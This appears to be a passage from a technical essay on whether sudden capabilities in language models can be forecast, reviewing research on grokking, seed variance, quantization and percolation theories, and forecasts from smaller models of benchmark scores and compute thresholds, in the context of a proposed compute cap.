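The scoring explains a large share of the jumps that researchers reported in 2022. All-or-nothing metrics account for nearly all of the annotated BIG-bench cases, and p^L (per-token accuracy raised to the power of the answer's length in tokens) reproduces the general shape of the arithmetic curves. Models that seemed unable to do a task also succeeded occasionally when given enough attempts. A jump on a benchmark is therefore poor evidence that something abrupt happened inside a model. The main exceptions in these data are the bend in the loss on phonetic transliteration and the flat start on MMLU, which show that the metric isn't responsible for every case.

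An advocate of a cap can accept all of this, because the case for a cap depends on whether anyone can predict where a skill will appear. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew that GPT-3 could add when they chose the metric on which its progress looked smooth. Their warning about the many combinations of tasks and metrics applies to smooth curves as well as to jumps. A researcher who has already seen the result and has about 40 metrics to choose from has a good chance of finding one that rises steadily towards it. To forecast the skill, the researcher would have had to choose the metric first, extrapolate it to a model nobody had trained, and state the exact score that would follow.

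When a task is long, a small difference in per-step accuracy can produce a large difference in the success rate. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.97 completes the task about 5 per cent of the time, while one with probability 0.99 completes it about 37 per cent of the time. A forecaster who expected 0.97 and got 0.99 would have predicted the smooth metric, per-step accuracy, very closely but underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of nearly eight.

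## Abrupt learning in small networks and theories of it

A company normally trains a frontier model once, on more text than anyone could read. Researchers studying small networks can write the training data themselves, repeat a training run hundreds of times and look inside the network at every stage. This lets them check whether a jump in performance recurs when they repeat the run, and whether anything changed inside the network beforehand.

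Some of these researchers follow one network as it trains and find a jump at a certain step, while others compare trained networks of different sizes and find a jump at a certain size. Only a jump with size is directly relevant to what a larger model will be able to do. A jump during training matters mainly for monitoring, because the model can gain a skill between one test and the next.

### Jumps during training

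The best-known example of abrupt learning during training is grokking, in which a network becomes good at new examples long after it has fitted the ones it trained on. Power, Burda and colleagues described it in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on tables of arithmetic such as division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. The network saw part of a table and had to fill in the rest. On division, it got nearly all the training examples right within about a thousand steps but needed close to a million to do as well on the others. For most of that time, it seemed only to have memorised the training examples.

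Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113. It had learned to treat each number as an angle and to add the angles using trigonometric identities, with only a few frequencies. The team then measured how well the network did at each point in training using those frequencies alone, and how well it did without them. Both measures changed steadily while the test score was still poor. The network first memorised its examples, then built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers, and finally lost the memorised answers because the training procedure penalised large weights. The test score rose sharply only in this last stage, after the network had already learned the general method.

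This shows that a network can progress gradually even when its score jumps abruptly. But Nanda and colleagues could design their measures only because they had worked out how the finished network did addition. Someone watching the first such network train would not have known what to measure. It is also unclear how far grokking applies to language models, which see most of their text only once or a few times. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues argue in *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (2024) that an early stage of perfect memorisation is unlikely to explain jumps in a network that never sees the same example twice.

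Sparse parity is a task with no such stage and no partial success. The input is a string of n bits, and the network has to discover which k of them matter. The right answer is 1 if an odd number of those k bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. With n = 100 and k = 3, there are 161,700 sets of bits to choose from. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits still does no better than chance, because the third bit reverses the answer half the time. Even a continuous metric therefore stays flat, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why the improvement looks sudden.

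Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) found in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that the network learns the right set of bits gradually rather than finding it by random search. Each training step moves the weights on the relevant bits slightly further than the rest, and these small differences build up until the network suddenly solves the task. The distance between the weights and their starting values grew throughout the flat stretch. This measure is more general than Nanda's because anyone can compute it without knowing the answer, but it shows only that the network is learning something, not what it is learning.

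Language models also go through at least one abrupt change early in training, when they form induction heads. An attention head is part of a transformer that brings information from earlier in the text to the current position. An induction head does this to continue a pattern that appeared earlier. If the name "Ms Okafor" has appeared once and the model reaches "Ms" again, the head finds the earlier "Ms" and raises the probability of the token that followed it. This requires another head in an earlier layer to label each token with the one before it, so the mechanism needs at least two layers.

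Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). According to Kendiukhov's *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025), every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after training on about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, just as its induction heads formed. Olsson's team measured in-context learning, a model's ability to predict better by using earlier parts of the same text. The resulting reduction in loss grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms).

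This jump occurs over training time and is a good example of an abrupt but forecastable change. Models of different sizes changed after similar amounts of text and gained about as much. A researcher who had seen this in small models could have predicted roughly when a larger model trained in the same way would change. They could not have used this method to predict the change in the first model where anyone saw it.

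### When researchers repeat the run

The benchmark curves of 2022 have one model at each size, whereas Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They kept the data and settings the same and changed the random seed, which determines a network's starting weights and the order in which it sees the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained 200 networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. None of the smallest networks could do the longer sums. At many larger sizes, the scores formed a low cluster and a high cluster, and more of the runs landed in the high cluster as size increased.

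This jump occurs over model size, and it shows how gradual change can produce a curve with a sudden rise. The most common score jumps at a certain size, although the share of runs that score above 20 per cent and the average score of those runs both rise gradually. A researcher who trains one network per size might draw several from the low-scoring cluster and then one from the high-scoring cluster, and mistake the difference for a breakthrough. On a counting task, for which the team trained 250 networks per size, one seed produced a sudden jump and another an almost straight line.

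Zhao and colleagues found the same clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous metric, the largest loss on any token in the answer. They also found a true threshold in the number of layers. One-layer networks never managed the longer sums at any width tested, and the high cluster appeared all at once at three layers. Most three-layer runs still failed, so a single run per size would have put the threshold too high.

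Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so the team approximated it. They took models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and trained 80 such copies on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice examination. The results for the 500-million-parameter model depended on the share of questions in the mixture:

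| Share of MMLU questions in the training text | Scores of the 80 copies |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | most near zero |
| 10 per cent | one cluster near zero, another at 25 per cent (the level of guessing) or above |
| more than 20 per cent | all at about the level of guessing or above |

With 1.5 billion parameters, every copy scored at about the level of guessing or better on the 10 per cent mixture. A larger model and more relevant data therefore both raised the odds of success. The loss on MMLU answers also split into clusters, while the distribution of ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak. The skill involved was basic, though. Copies in the low cluster failed because they didn't answer in multiple-choice form, and those in the high cluster had recovered only part of the original model's knowledge.

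These clusters limit how well anyone can forecast a single expensive run. Suppose a run has a 30 per cent chance of success, and scores 90 per cent if it succeeds and zero if it fails. A forecaster who knew the average score, 27 per cent, and predicted it for each run would be badly wrong every time. The best available forecast is a 30 per cent chance of success, and one run cannot show whether that figure was right. The chance is also hard to estimate from smaller models if the developer trains only one of each size. Three runs that each have a 30 per cent chance of success will all fail about a third of the time, and those failures will look like evidence that the skill is far away.

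Prediction is hardest at the sizes where success and failure are both common. In the addition experiment, most runs succeeded at the largest sizes, so a forecaster could reasonably predict that a much larger network would almost certainly have the skill. But larger networks did not always have a smaller spread of scores. In a test of turning English statements into questions, three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, while six-layer networks mostly scored 100 per cent but a few scored zero.

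If large models behave this way, the result also weakens the case that today's scale is safe. Existing models may lack a skill only by chance, and another training run of the same size might produce it. Suppose 20 developers each train a model with a 5 per cent chance of acquiring a dangerous skill. The chance that at least one model acquires it is 64 per cent. Some model would therefore probably acquire the skill at a scale well below the one a typical run needs, and a cap at the present scale would not prevent this.

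### How sudden skills add up to a smooth loss

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation of how the loss can fall smoothly while skills arrive suddenly. They suppose that a model's knowledge consists of many separate units called quanta. A quantum might be a fact, a rule or a small algorithm, and a model either has it or lacks it. They also suppose that models learn the most frequently useful quanta first, and that how often each quantum is useful follows a power law.

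The smooth curve follows in a few lines. Rank the skills by how often they help to predict a token, and suppose that each token depends on only one skill. Skill k is the relevant one for this share of tokens:

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ is the number that makes the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be u if the model lacks the relevant skill and v, which is lower, if the model has it. A model with the first n skills then has this average loss:

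L_n = v·(p_1 + … + p_n) + u·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

Because the shares add up to 1, this equals

L_n = v + (u − v)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

For large n, an integral gives a close approximation to the remaining sum, n^(−α)/(αζ), so

L_n ≈ v + [(u − v)/(αζ)]·n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to model size. The loss above its floor v then follows a scaling law, falling as a power of model size, even though the model acquired each skill in one step.

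The formula also shows that the loss gives little information about any one skill. Learning skill n closes about α/n of the remaining gap. Michaud and colleagues measured the exponent α to be 0.083 in Pythia, a family of open language models. With that value, learning the 10,000th skill closes about 1/120,000 of the gap, too little to see on a graph. The formula includes the frequencies of skills but not their content, so the curve would be the same whether the 10,000th skill was forming French plurals or choosing a reagent for a nerve agent.

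To test the mechanism, the team trained small networks on 500 sparse parity problems at once, each with its own three relevant bits out of 100, and made some problems much more common than others. They varied the network's width, the amount of data and the number of training steps. As each increased, the networks abruptly went from failing individual problems to solving them, roughly from most to least common, while the average loss followed a power law. The jumps therefore occurred with size as well as training time, though the results for size were noisier. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the random starting weights affected which problems a network learned, which fits what Zhao's team later found.

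Evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss of Pythia models, with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on many quanta, but admit that smooth learning might be a simpler explanation. They had only one training run per size, so some of the sharp drops may have been noise. A separate attempt to identify quanta inside the smallest model gave frequencies that fell with a slope of about −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08. The uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this result is compatible with the theory but only weak evidence for it.

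If the theory is right, it suggests a way to forecast. If a model needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn any skill, a skill ten times rarer in the training text needs ten times as much text. With α = 0.083, it also needs a model with about eight times as many parameters. The forecaster would have to know how often the skill helps to predict the training text, which is hard to count when the same skill can appear in many wordings.

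### Skills that depend on one another

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but Michaud and colleagues say a hierarchy might be more realistic. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model in which a network learns skills one after another. In the quantization model the loss falls faster with parameters than with training steps, while in the Domino model it can fall at the same rate with both, which seems closer to published scaling laws. We may therefore be able to infer something from the loss exponents about how skills depend on each other, but not what those skills are.

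Most dangerous tasks require several skills at once. If the success rates of the individual skills multiply, as they do for the tokens of a long answer, a model's ability to combine skills should lag well behind its ability at each one. Arora and Goyal (2023) argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* that the lag is small.

Arora and Goyal treat each piece of text as the product of a random handful of skills. A model's competence at a skill is the share of comprehension questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the same share for texts that need all of them. Arora and Goyal take the scaling law for the loss as given and assume that errors on these questions closely track the avoidable part of the loss. Increasing parameters and data tenfold cuts that part roughly in half. They use the mathematics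 of random graphs to conclude that competence at combinations improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10^14 possible sets of four, far more than a model could see in training. A model competent at even a tenth of these must be able to combine skills it never saw together. The improvement is gradual, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". This eases the concern about abruptness, but testers could examine only a tiny fraction of the combinations a model becomes able to use as it grows. The theory also concerns an average over random combinations in text like the training text, so it is of little use for predicting competence at a particular dangerous combination.

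In Arora and Goyal's theory, a model's skills improve gradually, while in Michaud's they appear suddenly. Both theories fit the same smooth loss curve, so measuring the loss more accurately would not show which is right.

Percolation theory gives a different account of how parts combine. Physicists use it to study, for example, when holes in a rock connect so that water can pass through. Lubana and colleagues apply it to an artificial language in which each thing can have only certain properties. Suppose a network has read that a man walks, a man is stoic and a lawyer walks. Walking links the lawyer to the man, so the network can infer that a lawyer may be stoic, although it has never seen those words together. No shared property links either of them to a telephone, which rings.

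With few links, the network can make inferences only within small, isolated groups. Past a threshold, most of the groups join into one, and the network can suddenly make inferences about pairs it has never seen. For a class of E things and K properties, this happens when the share of all possible pairs that the network has seen reaches about

p_c ≈ 1/√(E·K)

In the main experiment each class had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the formula gives a threshold of about 400 of the 162,000 pairs, or 0.25 per cent. Quadrupling the number of properties would double the number of pairs required.

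The network learned grammar within about 100 steps. At about 1,000 steps it abruptly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and soon afterwards it became much better at unscrambling sentences. After about 10,000 steps it began to work out which descriptions suit which things. It eventually got 30 to 35 per cent of these right, compared with the 20 per cent at most that it could have got by memorising the pairs it had seen. All these jumps came as training continued, in networks of one size. When Lubana and colleagues added properties, the last jump came later, and they report that the percolation model predicts this shift. This is encouraging for forecasters, because the team used a theory of the data to locate a change before looking at the score, but they had written the language themselves and so knew every link in it.

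*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) uses percolation theory to explain where the power law in the quantization model might come from. Two neighbouring pieces of data are linked if the same rule handles both, and each cluster of linked pieces amounts to one skill. Near the percolation threshold, cluster sizes follow a power law, as Michaud and colleagues assumed. Well above it, one huge cluster dominates, and a network improves by refining a single function instead of adding separate skills. Whether learning is abrupt would then depend on the structure of the data. Brill tested the theory on simulated data sets, so the tests don't show where ordinary text lies relative to the threshold.

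*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) applies similar mathematics to links between skills, but the jump it describes occurs as scale increases. Tasks whose skills are all at one level of difficulty improve abruptly. A benchmark that mixes levels improves more smoothly, because its score averages several jumps. Averaging doesn't smooth improvement on a task that fails unless every part succeeds.

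### Why larger models learn rarer tasks

None of these theories explains why a small model cannot learn a rare skill by training for longer. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to competition between tasks inside the network. When a small network sees an example of a rare task, it adjusts its weights, but many examples of common tasks overwrite the adjustment before the next rare example arrives. A larger network has enough capacity to master the common tasks. Once it has, they barely change its weights, so it can build on what it retained from the last rare example.

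The team worked this out exactly for simple networks that learn many tasks at once. Each feature of a task has a value equal to the task's frequency times the feature's importance to it. A network with room for N features keeps the N most valuable, so it learns a rare feature only if it has room for all the more valuable ones too. In one experiment, the team withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps and then supplied the missed examples all at once, keeping the total number the same. Narrow networks forgot the task between batches, while wide ones kept most of what they had learned.

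They then trained versions of OLMo, an openly documented language model, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. They inserted invented tasks, including a form of modular addition, into the ordinary training text at frequencies from about 1,000 examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks well enough to answer new examples. On modular addition, only larger models that saw the task often showed grokking. These results differ by model size, but five sizes with gaps of up to 15-fold can't show how sharp the change is.

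Huang and colleagues note that making a task more common in the training text may be a more efficient way to teach it than enlarging the model. Under a cap on model size or compute, developers could therefore still teach a model a rare skill by adding examples of it. By the same reasoning, removing such examples should raise the size at which the skill appears. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test very large models, models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, or extremely rare tasks.

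### From small networks to frontier models

The sparse parity results show that a network can learn abruptly even by a continuous metric, and the experiment with 500 parity problems shows that many abruptly learned skills can add up to a power law. But researchers chose parity because it allows no partial success, so we can't infer from these results what share of real skills are learned abruptly. The Pythia results suggest that most predictions of ordinary text improve more gradually.

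The experiments also don't show at what scale a frontier model will acquire a given skill. Training the largest OLMo model in Huang's study took at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about a sixtieth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3. None of these experiments included reinforcement learning, which developers now use to bring out much of what their models can do.

Internal measures of a network could still be useful if they gave advance warning of a jump. To show that one does, someone would have to choose the measure before training, see it move in a large model while the score was still flat, and then see the score rise. None of the measures described here has met that standard. Nanda and colleagues designed theirs after the jump, and Barak and colleagues studied small networks learning parity. Kendiukhov argues that developers could watch for early signs of unsafe behaviour during training and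 intervene, but presents this only as a possibility.

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tracked 91 simple tasks through the training of nine language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, testing each model about every 20 billion tokens. Models from different families reached a fixed accuracy on the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and they mostly learned combined tasks after the component tasks. This suggests that chance has less influence on the order of simple skills than Zhao's clusters might imply. The team also used similarities in how the models represented tasks internally to predict how the score on a combined task had changed over training, without using any of that task's earlier scores. The predictions explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model.

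But these are predictions over training time, and Liu and colleagues made them after training had ended. To obtain a task's internal representation, they used only prompts the model had answered correctly, so a model had to be able to do the task before they could predict when it had learned it. They also left out tasks whose scores hardly changed. Most of these tasks involved spelling a word backwards and had scores near zero throughout.

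## Forecasting a measurable skill from smaller models

Before a developer pays for a large training run, it can train a series of small models in the same way, test them on a skill, and extrapolate the results to predict the large model's score. Anyone can check that prediction once the large model exists. Several teams have published such checks since 2023, almost all for skills that small models already show to some degree.

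### The two-step method

Test scores are hard to extrapolate directly. A line drawn through the flat early scores misses both the later climb and the levelling off near 100 per cent. The loss on the correct answers usually changes more regularly. Forecasters therefore extrapolate that loss and convert it into a score afterwards:

1. They train small models of several sizes, measure each one's loss on the correct answers to a test, and fit a formula that gives this loss from compute, or from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.
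2. They plot the small models' scores against their losses and fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of guessing and flattens out near a perfect score.
3. They put the planned size of the large model into the formula, and put the resulting loss into the sigmoid.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) published a complete calculation of this kind in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. They predicted the scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. To do so, they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text for each size. The whole ladder took 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train the two large models.

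For MMLU, the ladder gave this formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. L is the loss on the correct answer per byte of text, a unit that depends less than a token does on how the developer splits up words. The sigmoid was

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83·(L − 0.62)))

When L is large, this gives an accuracy of 0.26, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the parameter term is 0.208 and the data term is 0.095, so the predicted loss is 0.753. The sigmoid converts that to an accuracy of about 51.5 per cent. These coefficients are rounded; with the exact ones, the team's forecast was within 0.6 percentage points of the real score of about 49 per cent.

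The method did much worse on some of the other tests.

| Test | Subject | Error for the 7-billion model (points) | Error for the 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | how an everyday scene continues | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa | social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
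| OpenBookQA | science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points. The models did better than forecast on both ARC tests, and underestimating a skill is more dangerous than overestimating it if the skill is harmful.

A forecaster can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the loss on each test fluctuated over the last ten saved copies of a small model. On tests where it fluctuated more, the sigmoid converted loss into score less accurately (the correlation was 0.82). But a small error in the predicted score can be luck. The team left BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, out of its main set because it was noisy. The predicted loss on BoolQ was wrong by 11 per cent, but the predicted score was wrong by under 2 per cent because the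 errors in the two steps partly cancelled.

The accuracy of the forecast also depends on which loss is used. When the team used the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on the test's answers, the forecast error on ARC-Challenge fell from 10.4 points to 0.9 for the smaller target, while the error on HellaSwag rose from 1.2 to 3.7. They learned this by comparing the forecasts with the finished models, which is impossible for someone choosing a loss to forecast a model that does not exist yet.

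### GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an earlier forecast, made for HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for short Python programs. A model can attempt each problem many times, and its pass rate is the share of attempts that work. OpenAI fitted a power law to the logarithm of the pass rate, averaged over problems:

−average of ln(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes rare successes informative. If each tenfold increase in compute halves the left-hand side, a typical pass rate of 1 per cent would rise to 10, 32 and 56 per cent over three such increases.

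OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The company set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It reports that its prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as accurate for most of the others, but that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI's report gives no figures for the errors and includes a graph for only one group.

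The fit also required problems that every model used had solved at least once in many attempts, since nobody can estimate a pass rate from zero successes. The method therefore works only for problems that small models can occasionally solve.

The same report describes a task on which extrapolation would have predicted the wrong trend. In "hindsight neglect", a model has to say whether somebody was right to take a bet. A person who accepts a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 for a 10 per cent chance of winning $5 has made a bad bet, even if they win. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that every worked example in the prompt shows a good bet that paid off or a bad one that lost. The model can therefore match the examples by using only the outcome, and then fail when a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

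Larger models had done worse than smaller ones on this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presented this as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict. A forecaster can't tell from a falling curve where it will turn. The task is also short, well defined and easy to score, so better measurement would not obviously have helped.

Meta used the two-step method for its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta fitted a curve to the ARC-Challenge loss of models trained with 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and extrapolated it to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 3,800 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. The forecast slightly underestimated the 405-billion-parameter model's performance. The paper shows this result for one benchmark and doesn't quantify the error.

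Meta's forecast covered a much greater distance than Bhagia's and seems to have done better on the same test. Part of the reason may be that Meta also used the older Llama 2 models, trained with more compute, to fit the sigmoid. Well below its midpoint x₀, a sigmoid with ceiling A and steepness k is almost a pure exponential:

A/(1 + exp(−k(x − x₀))) ≈ A·exp(−k·x₀)·exp(k·x)

Here x is any quantity that rises as the model improves, such as the negative of the loss. Scores from this early stretch determine k and the product A·exp(−k·x₀), but a high ceiling far away and a low one nearby fit them about equally well. A forecaster therefore needs scores from some models beyond the bend in the curve, or has to assume a ceiling. Bhagia's team assumed one by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and perfect accuracy.

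### Wrong answers and answer formats

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probability that models give to incorrect options, which the loss on the correct answer does not measure. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most tempting wrong answer 0.01, while a larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The loss on the right answer has fallen by 0.69, a large improvement, but the larger model gets the question wrong.

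Researchers know one cause of the problem but have no general fix for it. An obvious remedy is to extrapolate a loss that includes the wrong options. When Bhagia's team knew the value of this loss, they predicted accuracy better from it, with an average error of 2.75 per cent of the score instead of 3.6. But they could not extrapolate the loss precisely enough. On PIQA, which has two options per question, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83 per cent, so a small error in the loss produces a large error in the predicted score. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU, using this loss raised the error of the whole forecast from 0.6 points to 9.

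The format of a question can also make a skill hard to detect in small models. The ladder forecasts counted the option with the lowest loss, when scored as text, as the model's answer. In the more common format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Small models do no better than chance at this, so their scores showed no trend to extrapolate.

Bhagia and colleagues tracked the large models through training to see when the letter format began to work. Accuracy started at chance, rose rapidly, then grew slowly. Within each model, the rapid rise came at the same point on every test, around step 70,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model and step 20,000 for the 13-billion one. By the usual rule of thumb, those points correspond to about 1.2 × 10^22 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, respectively. This suggests that both models learned a general ability to use lettered options at a similar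 amount of compute, though with only two models the agreement could be a coincidence.

The largest ladder model had used only a sixth as much. A developer with only the ladder would have missed a jump less than an order of magnitude away that affected every test at once. The team could forecast MMLU in this format to within 0.4 points, but only by using results from up to halfway through the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the way through the 13-billion one. A warning at that stage still lets a developer stop a run early but comes too late to help decide whether to start it.

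### How often skills improve regularly

A published forecasting success might involve a test that researchers picked because its scores change predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examined how common such predictability is by classifying how accuracy changed as the loss fell on 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. On 18 of them, or 39 per cent, accuracy closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, accuracy declined, both rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend, or was too noisy to interpret.

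The 39 per cent figure measures how well one kind of curve fits, not how often forecasts succeed. Lourie and his co-authors count a task as irregular if a sigmoid describes it better than a straight line, even though the two-step method uses a sigmoid. Some flat or erratic curves have ordinary causes. BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but a trend appeared in another set with a wider range. Lourie and his co-authors dropped Social IQa from their analysis because the software behind the earlier study had the wrong answer key for it.

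Lourie, Hu and Cho's comparison of two research groups is harder to dismiss. The groups had trained models on some of the same text and given them ten of the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rose smoothly in one group's models and went up and down in the other's. The groups differed in details such as the wording of prompts and the number of answer options. Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training corpora appeared better for a given task. A forecast that works for one developer is therefore weak evidence that the same curve will work for another.

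Averages are easier to forecast than individual tasks. Gadre's team had predicted the average error over 17 tasks, but in Lourie's analysis of single tasks from the same study, most were irregular. Much of this difference arises because independent errors partly cancel when averaged. If forecasts for ten tasks are each off by about 10 points in independent directions, the forecast for their average is off by only about 3. This helps a developer predict whether a model will be better overall, but it is of little use for judging one dangerous skill, because the error in a single forecast isn't averaged with any others.

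### Better signals than loss

Some researchers have looked for a quantity that tracks skill more closely than loss or compute does. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed observational scaling laws, which use the benchmark scores of public models to estimate a hidden measure of ability. This avoids training a new series of models of increasing size, but it requires many models that already have useful scores.

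Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use solutions written by experts, who may be people or stronger models. They feed a solution through the model and measure how well it predicts each of the expert's tokens, for example by checking whether the token is among the five the model rates most likely. They then average these measurements over the solution, giving extra weight to tokens that are rare or that the model is unsure about. A model that cannot yet solve a problem by itself may still predict the important steps as it reads an expert's solution.

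Ten measures and eight ways of weighting them give 80 candidate metrics. To avoid picking one that fit only in hindsight, the team chose among them using only checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from early in training. They fitted each candidate to the first half of those checkpoints, kept the one that best predicted the second half, and then extrapolated to the end of training.

Patel's team tested the method on OLMo-3-7B, using its first 80,000 training steps to forecast its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss on web text and 5.5 for a sigmoid fitted directly to the logarithm of compute, a method the team credits to a 2024 paper by Owen.

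However, the new metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests. On OpenBookQA it was off by 6.9 points, while the compute curve was almost exactly right. On ARC-Easy it was off by 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast based on loss. Patel and colleagues call their metric "comparable" on the tests where it did worse, which is too generous for those two. All the forecasts concern one model at different stages of its training, and the team says it has not established whether the same regularity holds across model sizes.

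They also extrapolated on six harder benchmarks, including competition mathematics and programming. Across about a fourfold increase in compute, the average error was 3 per cent of the range the metric covered during training. They forecast the metric, though, not the number of problems the model would solve.

Post-training improves models in ways that a ladder of pretrained models does not cover. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, a version of the model that developers trained further to reason, Patel's team extrapolated the metric over nearly twice the training compute with an error of 3.8 per cent of its range. Across the saved copies, the ranking by this metric agreed well with the ranking by accuracy (an average correlation of 0.84). These results are encouraging for a developer partway through post-training who wants to know what continuing will bring. But the extrapolation is short, and a developer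 can't use a forecast that begins partway through a run to predict, before pretraining, how much reinforcement learning will eventually add.

A late change in the training text can also change a benchmark score. The Llama 3 engineers gave their 8-billion-parameter model practice problems from GSM8K in the last phase of pretraining, and its score on that benchmark rose by 24 per cent. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model had a negligible effect. A forecast from small models would go wrong if the developer used such material to train only the small models or only the large one.

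### From an error in loss to an error in compute

In most of these tests, researchers predict the score of a model of known size. The argument for a cap depends on the reverse, predicting how much compute it takes to reach a given level of skill. This is harder because loss falls so slowly with compute.

The earlier formula for a loss threshold applies here. If R* is the reducible loss (the loss above its floor) at which a skill appears, and a and b are the constants of the scaling law, the compute required is

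C* = (a/R*)^(1/b)

A forecaster who sets R* too high by a fraction e underestimates the compute by a factor of (1 + e)^(1/b). The table gives the factor for three exponents.

| Exponent b | 1/b | Factor from a 5 per cent error in R* | Factor from a 10 per cent error in R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| 0.12 | 8.3 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

The exponent b determines how much compute a given improvement requires. If b is 0.05, a forecasting error of 10 per cent is nearly as large as the improvement from a tenfold increase in compute. If b is 0.15, the same increase lowers the reducible loss by 29 per cent, so the error is about a third of the improvement.

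The exponent for real tests varies. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give a formula for it. If the loss falls with parameters as N^(−ι) and with data as D^(−κ), and the developer divides compute between them in the best way, then

b = ικ/(ι + κ)

Bhagia's fit for MMLU has exponents of 0.23 and 0.24, which gives b ≈ 0.12. The same calculation for all eight of the team's tests gives values of b from about 0.07 for CommonsenseQA to 0.26 for ARC-Easy. A 10 per cent error in R* would shift the predicted compute by a factor of 1.4 to 3.6, depending on the test.

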